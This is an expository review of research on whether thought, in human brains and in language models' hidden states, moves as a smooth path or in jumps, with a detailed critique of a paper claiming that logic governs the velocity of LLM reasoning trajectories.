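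Occasional mistakes could also produce this result. If a listener briefly settled on "ghost" in one trial out of ten, the average would bend in the same direction. Levy (2014), in *Examining the Tools Used to Infer Models of Lexical Activation*, looked for such mistakes in response times. If listeners sometimes pick the wrong word and have to correct themselves, similar names should slow only some responses and stretch the slow end of the distribution. Levy found that the whole distribution shifted instead. That counts against occasional mistakes, but it is what we would expect if listeners recognise each word in a single step that comes a little later when the names are similar. Discrete recognition would therefore require late recognition to explain the response times and mistakes to explain the bend toward "ghost", while gradual competition can explain both findings.

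In Levy's second experiment, some participants had a fast cursor and others a slow one. The distributions of curvature for similar and different names had much the same shape with the slow cursor, but not with the fast one. Cursor speed shouldn't change how people recognise words, so the matching shapes that Spivey and colleagues relied on may partly reflect their equipment.

### Straight movements and changes of mind

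Researchers can avoid the problem with averages by sorting individual movements by their shape. Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, did this with a replication of a 2007 experiment by Rick Dale and colleagues. Sixty people classified 19 animals by clicking on one of two categories. Some animals were typical of their category, and others, such as the whale, were not. The researchers assigned each movement that ended on the correct answer to the most similar of five standard shapes:

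| Shape of movement | Typical animals | Atypical animals |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 68% | 52% |
| Mildly curved | 16% | 12% |
| Gradual change of mind | 7% | 12% |
| Abrupt change of mind | 7% | 18% |
| Two abrupt changes | 2% | 8% |

In an abrupt change of mind, the cursor goes straight to the wrong answer and then across to the right one. With atypical animals, these abrupt changes more than doubled, while mildly curved movements became less common. If competition pulled every movement a little to the side, many straight movements should have become mildly curved instead. Wulff and colleagues point out that comparing average routes would wrongly suggest a small pull towards the other answer. *Lost to translation*, a study of how the design of such experiments affects their results, also treats abrupt changes as a problem for the continuous interpretation, because they suggest two responses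 carried out in sequence.

These results don't refute the experiment with candles and candy. A spoken word arrives sound by sound, so a listener's evidence builds up gradually, while someone reading "whale" sees the whole word at once. Spivey and colleagues accept that some tasks involve sudden changes of mind. When people had to click on a green square and a different square turned green in mid-movement, about 90% of their routes had the angular shape expected from two separate movement commands. Hand movements are therefore fairly good evidence for gradual competition between spoken words, but much weaker evidence for gradual movement between the answers to a question.

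### Steps and ramps in the brain

Averaging causes the same problem in recordings from neurons. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks towards one of two targets to report the direction of motion. Some neurons in its parietal cortex fire faster and faster, on average, as it decides in favour of one target. Many neuroscientists take this ramp as a sign that the monkey is gradually accumulating evidence.

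But suppose that in each trial a neuron jumps from 20 to 60 spikes a second at a random moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. By 0.3 seconds it has jumped in a quarter of the trials, so its average rate is 30. The average reaches 40 by 0.4 seconds and 50 by 0.5 seconds. It rises in a straight line, although in every trial the neuron fires only at 20 or 60 spikes a second.

Kenneth Latimer, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues (2015) fitted ramp and single-step models to individual trials and found that the step described about three-quarters of the neurons better. Michael Shadlen and colleagues objected in 2016 that the comparison depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence. In 2019 David Zoltowski, Latimer, Pillow and colleagues tried a more flexible ramp that could flatten out. It fitted about as many neurons as the step did, but many of the ramps were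 so noisy that the two models became hard to tell apart.

Newer recordings favour gradual change. Natalie Steinemann, Shadlen and colleagues (2024) recorded from many parietal neurons at once, which let them follow a single decision without averaging over trials. A small subset of the neurons carried a signal that drifted towards one choice while wandering at random, as expected from a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. This is good evidence for continuity but not for smoothness, because in the usual mathematical model of such a signal, the path has no jumps but is too jagged to have a velocity at any moment.

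Plans for arm movements look more discrete. In *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) showed two monkeys a pair of opposite targets, then told them after a delay which one was correct. During the delay, neurons for both directions became more active on average, as if the monkeys had prepared both movements. To examine single trials, the researchers combined the activity of many neurons and measured how close it came to the usual pattern for each direction. Simulated activity for two simultaneous plans passed their threshold for a double plan 84% of the time for one monkey and 87% for the other. The recorded activity passed it 6% and 3% of the time. The monkeys apparently prepared one movement and switched if it turned out to be wrong. The averages suggested two plans because the monkeys often favoured the same target of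 a pair.

An intermediate plan would have been useless to these monkeys, since the targets were on opposite sides. People who have to start moving before they know their target often aim between the possibilities. *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals* argues that this movement comes from a single plan rather than an average of two, since aiming for the middle can be the best way to start when the target is uncertain. The students who moved the mouse straight up before hearing a word may also have been following a single plan.

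All of these experiments involve choices between a few responses. They show that the brain's state can change gradually during some decisions, but a state halfway between choosing left and choosing right need not represent any concept.

### Switching without a blend

Whether thought must pass through a blend of two concepts to get from one to the other depends on how neurons represent concepts. In most models, a concept is a list of firing rates. If the rates change continuously from those for a candle to those for candy, the brain passes through other lists of rates on the way. If the route is direct, some of these lists will be mixtures of the candle and candy lists.

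Some theorists propose that concepts are patterns in the timing of spikes, called polychronous groups. Suppose a spike from neuron A takes 5 milliseconds to reach neuron C and 2 to reach neuron D, while a spike from neuron B takes 2 to reach C and 5 to reach D. C and D each fire only if two spikes arrive within a millisecond of each other. If A fires 3 milliseconds before B, both spikes reach C at the same time and C fires. If B fires 3 milliseconds before A, both spikes reach D at the same time and D fires instead. A and B each fire once in both cases, so their firing rates are the same, but the two timings could represent different concepts.

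Halfway between these timings, A and B fire simultaneously. Their spikes then reach both C and D 3 milliseconds apart, so neither C nor D fires. The intermediate timing does not represent a blend of the two concepts, and the brain could switch from one pattern to the other without activating both at once. A timing pattern also takes time to unfold, so there may be no single instant at which a concept is active. A path through concept space would require an active concept at every instant.

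The proposal shows that neurons could support jumps between concepts, but it is far from established that they represent concepts this way. Even if the brain represents concepts with firing rates, it need not blend them when moving from one to another. The activity for "candle" could fade before the activity for "candy" starts, in which case the brain would follow a continuous path through a state that represents neither.

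### Maps of meaning

A path needs a space as well as gradual change, and two brain-scanning studies suggest that the brain contains something like one. In 2012, Alexander Huth, Jack Gallant and colleagues scanned five people while they watched two hours of film clips. The researchers labelled the objects and actions in each second of film, using 1,705 categories, and estimated how strongly each small block of the brain responded to each category. They looked for the dimensions along which these response profiles varied most. One dimension shared by the participants separated moving things, such as people and vehicles, from things such as buildings and sky. When the researchers coloured each block of cortex by its position on the shared dimensions, the colours changed gradually across much of the surface.

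This is why the researchers called the semantic space continuous, but a scanner would also blur discrete patches into gradients. Each block contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If each neuron responded only to animals or only to vehicles, and the share of animal neurons fell from 90% to 70% to 50% along a strip of cortex, the blocks' responses would change gradually even though no neuron responded to both. The map also shows only where the brain responds to different categories, not how a thought moves between them.

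Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens (2016) came closer to studying movement. Their experiment built on grid cells, neurons that fire whenever an animal reaches any of a set of places arranged in a triangular lattice. When people move through a virtual landscape, grid cells are thought to make the scanner signal rise and fall with the direction of travel θ, roughly as

signal = a + b cos(6(θ − φ)),

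where φ is the orientation of the lattice. The signal therefore peaks in six directions, 60 degrees apart.

The researchers replaced the landscape with drawings of birds that differed in neck and leg length. Participants watched a bird change shape, imagined the change continuing, and chose the symbol they had learned to associate with the resulting bird. Neck length and leg length can be the two axes of a map, so the ratio between their changes gives a direction. If φ is 0, the signal should be strong when only the neck grows. It should be weak at 30 degrees, when the legs grow 0.58 times as fast as the neck, and strong again at 60 degrees, when they grow 1.73 times as fast. The scans showed this sixfold pattern in several regions that are also active when people find their way around, and its orientation was stable across sessions more than a week apart.

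This is the best evidence that the brain can treat two properties of a thing as the axes of a map and register a direction in it. However, the experimenters chose properties that vary continuously, and there is no equally obvious pair of axes for concepts such as candles and justice. They also showed the birds changing gradually on a screen. The signal depends on direction, so a person who imagined the rest of the change as a few separate birds along the same line might produce the same signal.

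### How people divide experience

Psychologists have also found that people divide continuous experience into parts. In the 1970s, Darren Newtson asked people to watch films of everyday activities and press a button whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. Viewers agreed fairly well on the boundaries. People can also divide the same film into shorter or longer events. For example, they may treat filling a kettle as one event or as part of a longer one, making tea.

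The divisions aren't only a product of the instructions. Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues (2001) scanned people watching films before the viewers knew they would have to divide the films up, and brain activity still changed around the moments they later marked as boundaries. In 2017, Christopher Baldassano and colleagues analysed scans of people watching an episode of the television series *Sherlock*. Their method described the activity as a series of stable patterns, so it would have found steps even in a gradual drift. But the method did not guarantee that the steps would coincide with event boundaries marked by other viewers, and in some regions they often did.

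Boundaries between events don't require jumps in brain state. Suppose the brain stays close to one state for 30 seconds, then moves smoothly to another within one second. Its path is continuous and has a velocity throughout, but a viewer would mark only one boundary. James's stream of thought, with its perchings and flights, has the same uneven pace. The research on events is stronger evidence against a steady flow of thought than against a continuous one. It also suggests that much of what people understand and remember belongs to the periods when the brain's state hardly changes.

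People also tend to remember the gist of a sentence for longer than its wording. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, built a language model on this idea. It stores each finished sentence as one vector and uses these vectors to predict later text. A comparable model without this memory needed 5 to 8% more training data to do as well, and the advantage shrank when the model stored arbitrary stretches of text instead of sentences. Sentences are therefore useful units for predicting text, but Borazjanizadeh and McClelland acknowledge that sentences don't correspond one to one with thoughts.

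### The path of a Cinderella story

The most direct attempt to trace human thought through a space of meanings also starts by dividing text into sentence-like units. Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, asked 1,100 people online to retell the story of Cinderella and to describe a typical daily routine. Participants typed their accounts and could see only the word they were typing. After exclusions, 960 Cinderella stories and 985 routines remained. The researchers' method, called VECTOR, turns each account into a path in three steps:

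1. A language model estimates where sentences could end, and an algorithm chooses the division whose parts most resemble sentences that another model wrote on the same topic. A typical Cinderella story has 16 of these parts, called utterances, and a typical routine has 14.
2. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each utterance into a vector of 1,536 numbers.
3. A set of classifiers turns each vector into probabilities that the utterance belongs to each of the main events, 8 for Cinderella and 11 for the routine. These probabilities are the utterance's position in what the researchers call schema space.

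The third step is included because similarly worded sentences can describe different situations in the story. "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" have a similarity of about 0.75 in the original vectors, where 1 is the maximum. The ballgown sentence and "a carriage made of food" have a similarity of only about 0.25, although they describe neighbouring moments in the story.

Nour and colleagues then measured three properties of the paths. Alignment is how well one person's steps can be predicted from everyone's. Momentum compares the distance between two utterances with the number of steps between them. The squared distance grows with the square of the number of steps on a steady straight path, but only in proportion to the number of steps on a random walk. Jumpiness compares the largest steps with those on a similar path with equal steps. For example, steps of 0.1, 0.1,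 0.1 and 0.9 are jumpier than four steps of 0.3, although both add up to 1.2.

Alignment and momentum were higher in schema space than in the original vectors, so the paths shared a direction. The paths were also jumpy in both spaces, even though the researchers had smoothed each one before measuring it. Nour and colleagues concluded that the flow of thoughts is "not smooth, but *jumpy*", and quoted James on flights and perchings. Zhou and colleagues read James in nearly the opposite way, citing him in support of a smooth curve.

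However, the method produces some of the jumps. Dividing an account into 16 utterances leaves only 16 points, so we can't tell from the data whether the writer's thoughts moved gradually from one to the next. The classifiers then exaggerate differences between events. If an utterance's score for an event rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the usual formula for turning a score z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), gives 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The middle steps are nearly four times as large as the outer ones, although the score rose evenly. In the Cinderella stories, the measure of jumpiness was 0.13 in schema space and 0.037 in the original vectors, a difference that the classifiers alone might explain.

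Nour and colleagues reply that the jumps also show up in people's typing, which doesn't depend on any language model. Participants paused for longer between utterances than within them, and longer still when the next utterance was further away in schema space. This held even after the researchers accounted for distance in the original vectors. These pauses are good evidence that the divisions and distances reflect something about the writers, but they don't show that the writers' thoughts jumped. Someone moving continuously at a steady speed would also need more time to cover a longer distance, while a sudden switch could take the same time whatever the distance. The pauses may also be longer because sentences on a new subject are harder to plan.

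Language models also supplied the geometry. One produced the vectors, and another listed the events and labelled the utterances used to train the classifiers. People supplied the words, the order and the pauses, but did not judge how far apart two utterances were. When the researchers applied the classifiers to 10,000 short stories written by language models, they again found that the stories tended to move forward through the events. Forward movement can therefore come from the way stories are written, without a human thinker.

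People's paths differ in ways that match other information about them. Participants who described their own speech and behaviour as eccentric had less predictable paths in schema space, a pattern that did not appear in the original vectors. But the differences are small. The correlation between a person's momentum in the two tasks was only 0.12, so one score accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in the other.

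Nour and colleagues chose tasks with a known order so they could check the method against it, and they regard this choice as a significant limitation. A person retelling Cinderella follows a plot someone else devised. When people work out a problem for themselves, they may go back, try several ideas at once or suddenly see the answer, and there is no agreed list of events from which to build the space.

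## Modelling a chain of reasoning as a smooth curve

Researchers can also trace a path inside a language model by recording its vectors while it reads or writes an argument. Zhou and colleagues (ICLR 2026) treat the recorded vectors as samples from a smooth curve, and they assume that a second smooth curve runs through human concept space. They claim that an argument's topic mostly determines where the model's curve lies, while its logic determines how the curve moves.

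### From sentences to curves

Take the argument "If thunderclouds develop, then heavy rain occurs. Thunderclouds develop. So heavy rain occurs." Zhou and colleagues describe it with four maps:

- Γ assigns the text a curve γ in concept space. A number s from 0 to 1 tracks progress, so after two of the three sentences the reader has reached γ(2/3).
- F assigns that curve its logical form, which here is "A implies B; A; so B". An argument about bank loans with the same form gets the same result.
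- Ψ assigns vectors in the model: y₁ to the first sentence, y₂ to the first two sentences together, and y₃ to the whole text.
- D takes the differences between successive vectors, y₂ − y₁ and y₃ − y₂.

Their smoothness hypothesis is that the vectors lie on a curve whose velocity v(s) exists everywhere and changes without jumps. They insist that the vectors are samples from an underlying curve, not just points to which someone has fitted one. The difference between two successive vectors is then the velocity added up over the interval between them:

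y₍ₜ₊₁₎ − yₜ = ∫ v(s) ds.

This proposition, which Zhou and colleagues call "Logic as Integrated Thought", is the fundamental theorem of calculus. It holds for every smooth curve, including one through the vectors for a text with no reasoning in it, such as a shopping list. Any evidence that logic controls the velocity therefore has to come from their experiment.

To measure how sharply a path turns, they use Menger curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points. An equivalent formula is

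c = 2 sin θ / ‖y₃ − y₁‖,

where θ is the angle between the two steps. A path through (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4) turns by a right angle, and its ends are 5 apart, so its curvature is 2/5 = 0.4. The circle has a radius of 2.5. If every distance doubles, the curvature halves to 0.2. If the third point is (7, 0), the path is straight and the curvature is 0. But the curvature is also 0 if the third point is (1, 0), although the path has then turned back on itself.

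### Thirty arguments in eighty versions

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 write 30 logical skeletons of 8 to 16 steps each, then put each skeleton into words for 20 topics, such as weather and finance, in each of four languages (English, Chinese, German and Japanese). That makes 2,400 sequences. The paper reports 2,430, which would be right if it includes the 30 skeletons themselves.

The researchers ran the sequences through six models from the Qwen and LLaMA families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For each step, they averaged the last-layer vectors of only that step's tokens. This differs from their definition, in which yₜ represents the whole text so far, though attention still lets earlier steps influence the vectors of later ones.

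They then compared sequences that shared a skeleton, a topic or a language. For positions and velocities they used the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Velocity" here means the difference between successive vectors. For curvature, they correlated the values along one sequence with those along the other. These are the results for Qwen3 0.6B:

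| What the sequences share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logic, with the steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The other models gave similar figures, with shared logic producing velocity similarities of 0.15 to 0.19 and curvature similarities of 0.46 to 0.58. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have internalised logic beyond surface form. They present this as evidence against the "stochastic parrots" view, associated with the linguist Emily Bender, that language models don't genuinely understand what they process.

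The pattern is consistent, but the similarity in velocity is small. A cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of 80 degrees, and unrelated vectors would be at about 90 degrees.

Subtraction also explains part of the contrast between position and velocity. Suppose one coordinate of a vector represents the topic (10 for weather, −10 for finance) and another represents the kind of sentence (0 for a rule, 1 for a fact). Moving from a rule to a fact takes the weather text from (10, 0) to (10, 1) and the finance text from (−10, 0) to (−10, 1). The positions point in nearly opposite directions, but both moves are (0, 1). Subtracting one position from the next removes whatever stays constant through a sequence, such as topic and language. It leaves whatever changes from step to step in the same way in both texts, which could be the logic or the wording.

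### Could the wording explain it?

Zhou and colleagues print one nine-step skeleton with its weather and finance versions. In the weather version, A stands for moisture converging over the city, B for thunderclouds and C for heavy rain, while H and J are about cold fronts and falling temperatures. The last two columns give the number of words in the English sentences, counting each reference to an earlier step as one word.

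| Step | Logic | Weather | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | B → C | 7 | 19 |
| 3 | for every x, H(x) → J(x) | 15 | 17 |
| 4 | H(a) | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | A | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | B, from 1 and 5 | 6 | 13 |
| 7 | C, from 2 and 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 8 | J(a), from 3 and 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 9 | C and J(a), from 7 and 8 | 13 | 20 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.57, about as high as the correlation in curvature between sequences with the same logic. One pair of texts proves little, but sentence length could plausibly affect curvature. Suppose that every token had a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. The average of n such vectors has a length of about 1/√n, so averages over longer sentences lie closer together. Three successive sentences of n tokens would form a nearly equilateral triangle, with a curvature of

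c = √(3n/2).

That is 2.7 for sentences of 5 tokens and 5.5 for sentences of 20. Two texts with long and short sentences in the same places would therefore have similar curvature profiles, even if their vectors had no direction in common. The effect is probably weaker in real sentences, because their tokens are related. Researchers could measure it by comparing texts with the same logic but different sentence lengths.

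Versions of a skeleton also share connectives. In the printed example, both English texts begin steps 1 and 2 with "if" and step 3 with "for any", and the German texts use the equivalents. Steps 6 to 9 refer to the same earlier steps by number in all four texts. Models trained on several languages may well give "if" and "wenn" similar vectors, so translation doesn't remove this overlap.

Repetition is harder to separate from logic. Thunderclouds appear in steps 1, 2 and 6 of the weather text, and the firm's ability to pay interest appears in the same steps of the finance text. A model could detect that step 6 repeats part of step 1 without detecting that step 6 follows from steps 1 and 5.

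The shuffled baseline doesn't settle whether the similarity came from the logic or from the wording. If the researchers shuffled each text separately, a sentence with "if" in one text would often line up with a conclusion in the other, so similarity should collapse in either case. Shuffling all versions of a skeleton in the same way would be more informative, because it would break the derivation but keep matching sentences together. Another useful test would compare "If A then B; A; so B" with the invalid "If A then B; B; so A", which uses the same connectives and much the same repetition.

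Other researchers have built some of the missing controls. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses 14 families of templates for stating an inference. For example, a rule can be written as "If the cube is little, then it is yellow" or "Cubes that are little are always yellow". The templates also vary the order of the premises and the word that introduces the conclusion, such as "therefore" or "hence". If Zhou and colleagues found the same similarities across such variations, wording would be a much less likely explanation for them.

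Studies of models' answers also support using this control. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), accuracy hardly changed between fixed templates but fell by about 25 points when a language model retold problems of similar size as stories. Detective stories were the hardest. The study attributes the drop mainly to distracting context and weaker cues to the logical structure. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) also reports that models have trouble capturing logical structure, and that encoding it explicitly helps them generalise. Both results suggest that a model may not treat two wordings of an argument alike, though neither concerns the shape of a trajectory. The texts in Zhou and colleagues' experiment are closer to the fixed templates than to the detective stories.

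### Many curves through the same points

Suppose the experiment had shown beyond doubt that successive differences reflect logic. It would still not have shown that the points lie on a particular smooth curve. Take a single coordinate with the values 0, 1 and 0 at times 0, 1 and 2. For any number c, the curve

y(t) = t(2 − t) + c·t(t − 1)(t − 2)

is smooth and passes through all three values, because the second term is zero at each of those times. Its velocity at t = 1 is −c. With c = 0 the coordinate is momentarily at rest, with c = 10 it is falling at a rate of 10, and with c = −10 it is rising at the same rate. The curves also disagree between the measurements. At t = 1.5, the first is at 0.75 and the second at −3. But on every one of them the coordinate falls by exactly 1 between t = 1 and t = 2, and this difference is all that the experiment measures.

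Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that many smooth curves are possible, and they use this to justify assuming one. But because many curves are possible, the data don't determine a velocity at any step, so the claim that "logic governs velocity" can only be about differences between steps.

The curves would matter more if the vectors between the measured points were also meaningful inputs to the model. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) proposes that vectors close to a token's vector can be meaningful inputs. Even if this is right, it applies only to vectors near a token's, not to all the vectors between two sentences.

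Zhou and colleagues concede that no experiment can rigorously verify smoothness. They reply that they assume it only to make the geometric framework well defined, and they do not claim that the model computes in continuous time. This is a reasonable defence of a convenient mathematical assumption, but it is hard to reconcile with their insistence that the vectors really are samples from an underlying smooth curve.

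They offer an informal check using six answers to one mathematics problem. The distance between successive vectors changed gradually from step to step. This doesn't show that the path is smooth, because a point that alternates between 0 and 1 also moves the same distance each time, yet reverses direction at every step.

Each vector in this check represents the whole text so far, which may smooth the path further. If each were the average of unrelated vectors of length 1, one for each step so far, the distances between successive averages would be about 0.71, 0.41 and 0.29, and would keep shrinking without any jumps, even though the steps were unrelated.

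Zhou and colleagues make stronger claims in a summary on a co-author's website than in the paper. They write there that valid inferences follow geodesics, the shortest paths within a curved space, and that experiments have validated the prediction that reasoning is smooth. The paper reports no test of geodesics, and its only check of smoothness is the informal one.

### The proof that a smooth curve exists

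The paper's appendix tries to construct a smooth curve from the model itself, by letting each token fade in. In a text of N tokens, token i has a strength of

m = g(sN − i),

where g is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The construction multiplies the token's vector and its positional information by this strength. Most operations in a transformer are smooth, so its output should change smoothly as the token fades in.

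But the network also has to treat each token as either present or absent, and Zhou and colleagues use a hard mask for this. They prove that the curve is smooth on any interval where the mask stays fixed. They then conclude that the whole curve is smooth, without showing that the pieces join up when the mask changes.

They may not join up, because a token of strength zero still affects the output of attention. A token's weight in attention is proportional to the exponential of its score. A vector of zeros has a score of 0, so its weight is proportional to e⁰ = 1, not 0. Suppose the text contains one token, with a value of 4 and a score of 0, so attention returns 4. When a second token enters at zero strength, the output jumps from 4 to 2, the average of the two tokens' values, 4 and 0.

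The construction can be repaired by fading in the attention weight instead of the vector:

a = Σ mⱼ e^(scoreⱼ) xⱼ / Σ mⱼ e^(scoreⱼ).

If the second token has a value of 8 and a score of 0, attention now returns (4 + 8m)/(1 + m), which rises continuously from 4 when m = 0 to 5.3 when m = ½ and 6 when m = 1. The final average over tokens needs the same weights. With these changes, the output is smooth from the first token on, at least in networks whose other operations are smooth. So Zhou and colleagues are probably right that such a curve exists, although their proof doesn't establish it.

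The proof has a smaller gap at the ends of sentences, where the curve has to pass through the measured vector. The last token must be at full strength at that point, so g(0) must equal 1, but the proof's conditions guarantee full strength only slightly later. With a symmetric g, for example, the last token would be at half strength when the sentence ends.

Choosing a function with g(0) = 1 fixes this, but the curve then has zero velocity at the end of every reasoning step, whatever the step's logic, and moves only between those points. Since g never exceeds 1, it reaches its maximum at 0, where its slope must be zero. Every other token is either fully present or fully absent at that moment, so nothing in the input is changing.

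A path can also turn any corner and still count as smooth if it stops there. Someone who slows to a halt at a street corner and then sets off at a right angle has a well-defined velocity throughout. A smooth curve in this sense can therefore exist even if reasoning moves in straight lines between separate points.

### An alignment that always exists

The link to human thought is a map that Zhou and colleagues call the canonical alignment:

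A = Ψ ∘ Γ⁻¹.

It takes a curve in concept space, finds the text the curve came from, and returns the model's trajectory for that text. This only requires Γ to be one-to-one, so that no two texts share a concept curve.

This map exists whatever concept space is like. Suppose we number all the texts and let Γ send text n to a horizontal line at height n on a sheet of graph paper. The alignment then sends the line at height 7 to the model's trajectory for text 7. Going from the text to the line and then to the trajectory gives the same result as going directly from the text to the trajectory, so the diagram of maps commutes. It commutes even though graph paper doesn't mirror the model, so a commuting diagram doesn't show that concept space mirrors the model.

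Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Γ can't be one-to-one for all of language, since different sentences can mean the same thing. They suggest restricting Γ, for example to groups of paraphrases. But the model gives paraphrases different vectors, so a group has no single trajectory unless someone picks one sentence to represent it.

Their own data have this problem. The 2,400 texts express only 600 contents, each in four languages. If concept curves don't depend on language, four texts share each curve. The alignment would then have to map each curve to four trajectories, which the position similarities suggest lie in quite different places.

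The alignment would be informative about human concepts if it had to meet a further condition, such as sending nearby concept curves to nearby trajectories, or predicting the trajectories of some texts with a map fitted to others. Both conditions require a way to locate concept curves independently of the model. But Zhou and colleagues don't list the points of concept space, define a metric on it or give a procedure for finding where a person's thought lies in it.

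The lower half of their diagram raises a more substantive question. It puts a question mark between formal logic and the differences between a model's vectors, and the experiment bears on that link. The measurements don't require concept space, the alignment or a smooth curve, because a difference can be computed from two points and a Menger curvature from three. The finding that texts with the same skeleton have somewhat similar differences would hold even if the model jumped from one sentence to the next.

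The models only read arguments that GPT-5 had written, and Zhou and colleagues explicitly leave generation out of their theory. Their results therefore can't show whether a model whose vectors follow the usual pattern is more likely to reach a correct conclusion.

### Zigzags and random walks

Studies of models that write their own reasoning have looked for such a connection. Their trajectories are easy to confuse because they often run over different things. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, each point is a sentence at the model's last layer. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) instead describes that work as following a single token through the layers, and the co-author's website partly does too. The 2026 paper's own trajectories run over tokens at a fixed layer.

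The trajectories over tokens don't look smooth. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) analysed more than 25,000 chains of reasoning that models with 8 and 70 billion parameters produced in law, science, programming and mathematics. The average cosine between consecutive steps was about −0.4 in every subject and at both model sizes. For closely spaced points on a smooth curve, it would be near 1, because consecutive steps would point in nearly the same direction.

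Anderson suggests that attention and the model's other sublayers push in opposite directions. But unrelated points would give an even lower cosine between successive steps. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be unrelated vectors of length 1. The steps y₂ − y₁ and y₃ − y₂ each have a squared length of 2. They share only y₂, which is added in the first step and subtracted in the second, so their cosine is −1/2. If neighbouring vectors have a correlation of r, which fades to r² two tokens apart, the cosine becomes −(1 − r)/2. A correlation of only 0.2 gives −0.4. The universal zigzag may therefore show little more than that successive tokens have rather different vectors.

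Conversations show a similar pattern. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) treats each turn in an exchange with a model as a point. For most combinations of task and model, successive updates pointed in partly opposite directions. Correct runs reversed less than incorrect ones. For correct programming runs, the median was slightly positive (0.127), so those updates tended to continue in the same direction.

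None of this rules out a smooth curve, because a smooth wave sampled once every half cycle also alternates between high and low. But a token is the smallest step in a text, so there are no finer samples that could reveal such a wave.

### What length does to a path

Gjølbye and colleagues found that the length of a text can distort the shape of its path. They measured directness, the distance between a path's ends divided by the distance travelled along it. A random walk of T equal steps ends about √T steps from its start, so its directness is roughly 1/√T. Directness therefore falls from about 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.05 after 400, even though the steps are generated in the same way throughout.

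They compared models trained for reasoning with matched models that weren't, on 500 problems each in programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold. Harder problems had less direct paths, but models also write more on harder problems. When they removed the part of directness that length predicted, the reasoning models' paths were more direct on harder problems.

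The correction mattered most in programming, where the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for the others. In satisfiability the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.24, and in mathematics both correlations were weak. Reasoning training was therefore associated with a different kind of path only in programming, and looking at the raw paths alone would have given the wrong direction.

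Length may also affect the results in *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that correct reasoning moves farther and turns less sharply than incorrect reasoning. The paper measures movement by dividing the distance between a path's ends by the number of tokens, T, which for a random walk again gives about 1/√T. Models that reason at length tend to write less when they get the answer right, so correct answers could score higher on this measure just because they are shorter.

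Jiang and colleagues also measure paths in only eight dimensions, which they choose using labelled examples to separate correct from incorrect reasoning. For one model on a set of mathematics problems, their method had a 74.9% chance of ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one, compared with 74.7% for a standard linear classifier. The advantage was clearer on a set of difficult science questions, at 83.0% compared with 75.9%.

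*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) combines the change in hidden states between neighbouring tokens with the change between layers into a single measure. Correct solutions by reasoning models tended to score higher than incorrect ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the measure still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length. The difference was weaker for models without reasoning training and for questions that mostly require knowledge.

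### How far the studies agree

These findings are compatible, since a model that is solving a problem correctly may both take larger steps and reverse direction less often. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tried to identify correct answers from the velocity, acceleration and curvature of vectors as they changed from layer to layer. Velocity worked best, but no measure was reliable across datasets, and the results were even less consistent for a second model. A small neural network that received the full differences between layers did better. The directions of the changes evidently contain information that a single number for speed or curvature leaves out.

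The studies also disagree about how general the patterns are. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the same similarities in models of every size they tested, and suggested that a universal property might explain them. Anderson found that paths in legal reasoning were much better aligned with one another at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, scoring 0.94 rather than 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Paths in science and mathematics did not reorganise to a comparable degree.

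*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) applied the curvature measure of Zhou and colleagues to chains of reasoning of different depths. The measure was stable in BERT, an older model in which each token can draw on the words before and after it, but much less stable in models that read only from left to right, the type Zhou and colleagues used.

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mathematical reasoning, the vectors for successive steps occupy different regions in a regular order. Models already had this structure before reasoning training. Correct and incorrect solutions followed similar routes at first and separated only in the later steps. The regular order could fit either a smooth curve through the regions or a series of jumps between them.

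Other researchers model reasoning as a sequence of discrete steps rather than a smooth curve. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) sorts reasoning steps into a few clusters and describes a chain of thought as a series of switches between them. *Chaos in reason* (2026) treats text generation as a rule that produces each discrete state from the previous one, and examines whether small initial differences grow as they do in chaotic systems.

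*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) assumes continuous time but adds random noise at every instant. As in the usual model of how the brain forms a decision, the path is continuous but too jagged to have a velocity. Zhou and colleagues say that logic controls velocity.

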